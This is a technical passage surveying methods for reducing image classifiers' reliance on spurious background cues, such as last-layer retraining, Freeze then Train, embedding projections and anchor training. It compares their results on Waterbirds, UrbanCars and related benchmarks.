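The encoders in these experiments learn most of their bird features before they are trained on Waterbirds. When Izmailov and colleagues fitted a classifier to balanced data without fine-tuning the encoder on Waterbirds, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 reached 88.2% accuracy in the worst group. Fine-tuning the encoder beforehand raised this to 92.9%. For a ConvNeXt Large pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, fine-tuning made almost no difference: worst-group accuracy was 94.0% without it and 94.3% with it.

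ImageNet-21K includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes, so an encoder trained on it has already learned to tell them apart. Izmailov and colleagues therefore warn against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning, especially after large-scale pre-training. Fine-tuning mattered more on their other datasets. On CelebA, the best result was 88.3% without fine-tuning and 92.2% with it.

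This limits what we can conclude from last-layer retraining on Waterbirds. The experiment shows that fine-tuning a pre-trained encoder on biased images preserves its bird features and improves them a little. It is much weaker evidence that a network can learn good features from biased images in the first place.

*SpurLens* (2025), which looks for spurious cues in models that answer questions about images, notes that such models may fail on Waterbirds because its composite images look unnatural. All the models the paper examined did worse when the background conflicted with the bird, but with composites it is hard to say how much of this drop would occur on real photographs.

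The results on Waterbirds and NICO++ also differ in more than which repair method scores highest. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* finds that methods' scores on the two datasets are negatively correlated. The scores vary about equally on both datasets, so a ceiling on one of them doesn't explain the negative correlation.

### Core cues the network never learned

Last-layer retraining can't recover a core cue that is missing from the embedding. To find out when this happens, Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from random weights on images made of two pictures, one above the other. The top picture was a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as the spurious cue. The bottom picture, which determined the label, was another handwritten digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck.

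When the digit at the top matched the label in every training image, the networks relied on it completely and scored 0% in the worst group. Retraining still gave high accuracy if the bottom picture was a digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck. When the top digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, retraining worked well for all three kinds of bottom picture.

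The slowdown that Qiu and colleagues studied is a likely reason. If the spurious cue is paired with the core cue in every training image, the gradient towards the core cue falls to zero once the network has learned the spurious one, so the network has to learn the core cue before then. That may be possible for a simple digit but not for a truck. A pre-trained encoder avoids this problem if it already has the core feature, as the ResNet-50 did for birds.

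### Noisy core cues

Fine-tuning can also damage features that were good to begin with. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, argue that this happens when the core cue is a noisier guide to the training labels than the spurious cue is. In a simplified version of their model, a core signal s determines the label up to some noise, so that y = s + ε_core. During training the spurious cue is t = y + ε_spu, while in the test it is pure noise, t = ε_spu. If the two noise terms have variances η_core² and η_spu², the combination with the lowest training error is

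αs + (1 − α)t, with α = η_spu² ÷ (η_core² + η_spu²)

Suppose s has a variance of 1 and the network keeps only this combination as a single feature. If the core noise has variance 0.01 and the spurious noise 0.09, then α = 0.9. In the test the feature is 0.9s + 0.1ε_spu, from which a retrained classifier can recover 99.9% of the variation in s. With the noise levels swapped, α = 0.1 and the feature becomes 0.1s + 0.9ε_spu. The signal then contributes a variance of 0.01 and the noise 0.0081, so even the best retrained classifier recovers only 55% of the variation in s, because scaling up the feature scales up the noise by the same factor.

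A real embedding has many numbers and could keep the two cues separate. Ye and colleagues' theorems allow for several features but still assume a linear network whose embedding is much smaller than its input. To test the idea on real networks, Ye and colleagues changed up to 10% of the Waterbirds labels to the wrong class, keeping the share of images whose background disagrees with the label at 5%. They compared retraining on a fine-tuned ResNet-50 with retraining on the original ImageNet encoder. Fine-tuning improved worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points when no labels were changed. It already lowered accuracy when 6% were changed, and lowered it by 5.5 points when 10% were changed.

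Their remedy, called Freeze then Train, keeps the main directions of variation in the original embeddings as a fixed part of the new embedding and fine-tunes a second copy of the encoder to supply the rest:

| Training labels changed | Ordinary fine-tuning | Freeze then Train | Original features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| 4% | 92.8% | 92.9% | 92.6% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% |

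All three columns give worst-group accuracy after retraining on balanced backgrounds. The researchers used only two groups, birds on land and birds on water, because wrong labels make the usual four groups unreliable. This makes the numbers higher than they would be with four.

At the highest noise level, leaving the encoder unchanged worked best. Fine-tuning on the labels had shifted the model towards the background, damaging the features as well as the final classifier.

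### The need for balanced data

Retraining on balanced data requires someone to know the cue and label it in the held-out images. Earlier studies suggested this might be avoidable, because retraining on a held-out part of the training set sometimes helped even though that part was just as unbalanced. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

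The first suspected explanation was neural collapse, in which long training squeezes the embeddings of each class towards a single point. Majority images would determine where that point lies, and held-out images, which don't collapse, might then lead to a fairer classifier. But collapse didn't seem to occur within the usual length of training.

The balance of the groups explained the results much better. Retraining did much better than ordinary training when the held-out set was more balanced than the training set, but no better when the two sets had the same balance. According to Hill and colleagues, the methods that had seemed to work without group labels were balancing the groups indirectly.

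One of these methods, automatic feature reweighting, gives each held-out image a weight proportional to

exp(−γp) ÷ (number of held-out images in its class)

where p is the probability that the original network gives to the correct label. Suppose 95% of a class follows the usual pairing and gets p = 0.99, while the other 5% gets p = 0.05. With γ = 3, each minority image counts about 17 times as much as a majority image, so the minority supplies 47% of the total weight for the class. Nobody had to label a background.

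In the noise experiment, Ye and colleagues also tested Just Train Twice, which trains a first network and then emphasises the images it got wrong. The method assumes that these are mostly minority images, but some will have wrong labels. After retraining on balanced backgrounds, its worst-group accuracy fell from 93.3% with no changed labels to 78.6% with 10% changed, a larger drop than with ordinary training. Waterbirds contains some wrong labels of its own, so this could affect published results too.

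### Deleting cues from frozen embeddings

Some repairs leave the encoder frozen and edit its embeddings before anyone fits a classifier. The simplest removes one direction. If u is a direction of length 1 that represents the background, the edited embedding is

z′ = z − (z · u)u

No linear classifier can then use anything that lies along the direction u. With a model such as CLIP, the user can estimate u from text, for example by subtracting the embedding of "a car on a country road" from that of "a car on a city street". This still requires naming the cue, and several recent methods use a language model to do that.

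Mertia and colleagues compared such methods on UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object usually match the type of car. They used a large frozen CLIP encoder and fitted a linear classifier after each edit. PRISM uses a language model to guess the misleading cues from the class names and to write descriptions that vary them. It then learns a projection that makes descriptions look alike if they differ only in a cue. PRISM-mini removes the cue directions without learning, and RoboShot also uses cues suggested by a language model. In another test, Mertia and colleagues gave both versions of PRISM the true cues.

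| Edit | Source of the cues | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None needed | 81.2% | 38.7% |
| RoboShot | Language model | 72.4% | 8.1% |
| PRISM | Language model | 61.5% | 3.2% |
| PRISM | Researchers | 67.9% | 17.7% |
| PRISM-mini | Language model | 73.8% | 11.3% |
| PRISM-mini | Researchers | 76.6% | 21.0% |
| Map learned from image pairs | None needed | 90.6% | 81.2% |

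The worst group here is the one with the lowest accuracy among those in which both cues conflict with the car. The percentages from single runs are all multiples of 1/62, so each of these groups probably has 62 test images. In the worst group, the unedited classifier would then be right on 24 images and PRISM, guided by the language model, on two.

Wrong guesses explain part of the failure. A language model can predict that trucks often appear on country roads, but there is no reason for it to predict a fireplug or a cow beside the car, because the dataset's makers put these there. Even with the true cues, however, every edit did worse than making no edit.

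Mertia and colleagues think the two cues overlap too much. They measured a cosine similarity of 0.58 between the text directions for the background and the second object, after excluding the part due to the class. Deleting the background direction would therefore leave √(1 − 0.58²), or about 81%, of the length of the second object's direction. The classifier can then rely on this remainder instead, just as Li and colleagues found that suppressing one cue in UrbanCars can increase reliance on another.

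This can't be the whole explanation, because projecting out both directions together removes each completely, however much they overlap. The edits may also remove information about the car, as Mertia and colleagues suggest, which would fit the drop in overall accuracy. Alternatively, the encoder may store each cue in several directions, as in the earlier experiment on portraits, and the text may help find only some of them.

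Results on other datasets were mixed. BAR contains photographs of six actions, each usually shown in a typical place. When 1% of its training images broke this pairing, PRISM raised worst-group accuracy from 70.4% to 81.7%. On Waterbirds, PRISM lowered worst-group accuracy from 73.7% to 64.8%, so these edits can fail even when a dataset has only one intended cue and the class names nearly reveal it.

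### Separating similar images from different classes

The most successful method in the UrbanCars comparison works without a description of the cues. It relies on the finding that the most similar images from different classes nearly always share a background or a second object. If a sedan and a truck both stand on a field road, the road contributes about equally to both embeddings, so much of the difference between them comes from the vehicles. Pushing the two embeddings apart should therefore strengthen vehicle features more than background features.

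Mertia and colleagues collect these pairs in a set P. A second set, Q, contains pairs from the same class with unusually low similarity, some of which differ in background. They then learn a square matrix W that transforms every embedding x into Wx. If s_ij is the cosine similarity of images i and j after the transformation, the loss is

average over P of max(0, s_ij − m_push) + average over Q of max(0, m_pull − s_ij)

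The first part pushes similar images from different classes apart until their similarity falls to m_push. The second pulls dissimilar images of the same class together until their similarity reaches m_pull. The matrix starts as the identity, so it changes nothing at first. After training it, the researchers fit an ordinary linear classifier to the transformed training images. They use class labels throughout but no labels for the cues.

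Training images whose cues conflicted with their class lay on average 47% of the way towards the other class in the original embeddings, and 11% after the transformation. Both parts of the loss were necessary. In single runs, worst-group accuracy was 83.9% with both, 48.4% with pushing alone and 6.5% with pulling alone. Pulling alone probably fails because most images in a class share the usual background, so drawing them together does little to separate the vehicle from the scene.

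The method also works with encoders that have no text part, such as DINOv3:

| Frozen encoder | Worst group, original embeddings | Worst group, transformed embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 38.7% | 83.9% |
| SigLIP | 62.9% | 87.1% |
| DINOv3 | 80.6% | 83.9% |

If the worst group has 62 images, the gain on DINOv3 amounts to two images, which could easily be chance. The difference between the original encoders is larger. Before any repair, a linear probe on DINOv3 did about as well as a repaired probe on CLIP, so the choice of encoder can matter as much as the repair.

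The CLIP result also implies that the original embeddings contained enough information to classify most of the difficult cars. Since w · (Wx) = (Wᵀw) · x, a linear classifier on the transformed embeddings is nearly the same as a different linear classifier on the original ones. The only difference is that the method rescales each transformed embedding to length 1. Ordinary training produced a poor set of weights, and the transformation made a better set easier to find. Whitening works in a similar way, by changing which directions are easy for the classifier to use.

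The gain was smaller on Waterbirds, where the transformation raised worst-group accuracy from 73.7% to 80.0%. In other experiments with CLIP models, retraining on balanced data has raised it above 90%. Labels for the cue therefore still seem valuable when a user can get them.

### Pre-training on random backgrounds

One can also train the encoder to ignore backgrounds, rather than correct the classifier or the embeddings. Researchers have done this for years by placing objects in new scenes, as Xiao and colleagues did with ImageNet-9 in 2020.

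In May 2026, Zaazou and Thomas proposed a version for CLIP-type encoders that makes use of the way these encoders add object and scene information. It has two stages:

1. Paste one object, such as a bird, onto ten random backgrounds. Compute the ten embeddings with the original encoder, average them and scale the result to length 1. This average is the object's anchor.
2. Paste the object onto new random backgrounds and train the encoder to give every new image an embedding close to the anchor.

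If each embedding is roughly an object part plus a scene part, averaging an object's embeddings over ten backgrounds keeps the object part and blends the scene parts. This divides the variance from individual scenes by the number of backgrounds, here ten. The average still contains a general scene component, but it is the same for every object and so doesn't help to tell them apart.

The second-stage loss is 1 − cos(embedding, anchor), averaged over the new images. It is lowest when the background has no effect on the embedding. After this training, the user freezes the encoder and fits an ordinary linear probe.

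Zaazou and Thomas tested the method on two versions of Waterbirds. In one, 95% of training images had the matching background, as usual. In the other, all of them did. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Method | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the original encoder | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 72.6% | 23.8% | 70.3% | 19.4% |
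| Last-layer retraining | 91.3% | Not tested | 92.2% | Not tested |
| Label training on the same composites | 82.7% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| Anchor training | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

In the 100% version, a probe can fit the training labels using either the bird or the water, because no minority images separate the two. Last-layer retraining can't help without such images to balance the data. Anchor training removes the ambiguity before the probe is trained by making the encoder respond to birds and ignore scenes.

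But the encoder had seen the combinations that were missing from the downstream training set. Zaazou and Thomas made their composites from about 5,000 CUB birds and from Places scenes, the same two collections that Waterbirds comes from. They left out every bird in the Waterbirds validation and test sets, but their composites still showed waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

The comparison in the fourth row controls for this by using the same composites and the same amount of computation to train the encoder to predict the bird's class from labels. Anchor training did 20 points better with CLIP at 100%, so extra images alone don't explain its success.

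In another test, the researchers replaced the anchors with two arbitrary vectors, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds. Worst-group accuracy was still 90.2% on Waterbirds, but on real photographs from CounterAnimal it was only 11.7% for telling bramblings from bulbuls and 7.1% for telling ptarmigans from prairie chickens. All four are landbirds, and the training had pushed all landbirds towards one embedding. An encoder can therefore do very well on Waterbirds after losing much of its ability to distinguish between kinds of bird.

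With proper anchors, the method improved worst-group accuracy on both of these pairs by more than ten points over the original encoders. It also helped with new kinds of object. In one test, a CLIP encoder was anchor-trained on vehicles other than trucks and motorbikes. A linear probe on that encoder then learned to tell cars from trucks using NICO++ photographs in which every car was on grass and every truck on water. Its worst-group accuracy was about 30 points higher than with the original encoder.

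The method needs cut-out objects, but not many. Fifty birds on enough different backgrounds gave results within 3% of those from the full set. Rough outlines also worked fairly well. Rectangular boxes, which include some of the original background, lowered worst-group accuracy on the 100% version from 91.6% to 82.5%.

Further training can undo the repair. When Zaazou and Thomas fine-tuned the encoder on the biased Waterbirds training set, its worst-group accuracy fell sharply, so they recommend keeping it frozen. An encoder that ignores backgrounds can evidently learn to use them again if they predict the downstream labels. Fine-tuning on balanced data might not have this effect, but they don't report testing this.

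### What an encoder loses with the background

Anchor training makes CLIP much worse at recognising scenes. Zaazou and Thomas compared zero-shot accuracy before and after training on birds:

| Class | Original CLIP | After anchor training |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 76% | 94% |
| Waterbird | 68% | 75% |
| Classroom | 93% | 0% |
| Ocean | 81% | 1% |
| Canyon | 92% | 1% |
| Pond | 90% | 41% |
| Windmill | 97% | 70% |
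| Igloo | 93% | 81% |

Some scenes with one prominent object, such as a windmill or an igloo, survived better than open landscapes and rooms. These figures show that the image embeddings no longer match the written descriptions of the scenes, but they don't prove that the scene information is gone, since a linear probe trained on scene labels might still find some of it. Changing the background between land and water also moved a bird's average embedding less. The shift, relative to the ordinary spread of the bird's embeddings, fell from 30.4 to 2.2, so the encoder still responds slightly to the background.

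Removing background information from the encoder hurts tasks that depend on the scene. Zaazou and Thomas give the example of a raised arm, which could belong to a golfer or to someone hailing a taxi, depending on the surroundings. Last-layer retraining keeps this information because it leaves the encoder unchanged, so one user can fit a classifier that ignores water while another uses the same embeddings to find photographs of lakes.

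Anchor training also requires a cue that can be cut away from the object. This suits camera-trap images, where the animal and the fallen log occupy different parts of the picture. It wouldn't work for gender in a portrait labelled by hair colour, because the face and hair belong to the same person. Zaazou and Thomas also suggest using it on medical images, including to remove scanner artefacts, but many cues in medical images affect the whole image. A piece of tissue cut out of a slide and pasted onto another background would still carry the hospital's stain.
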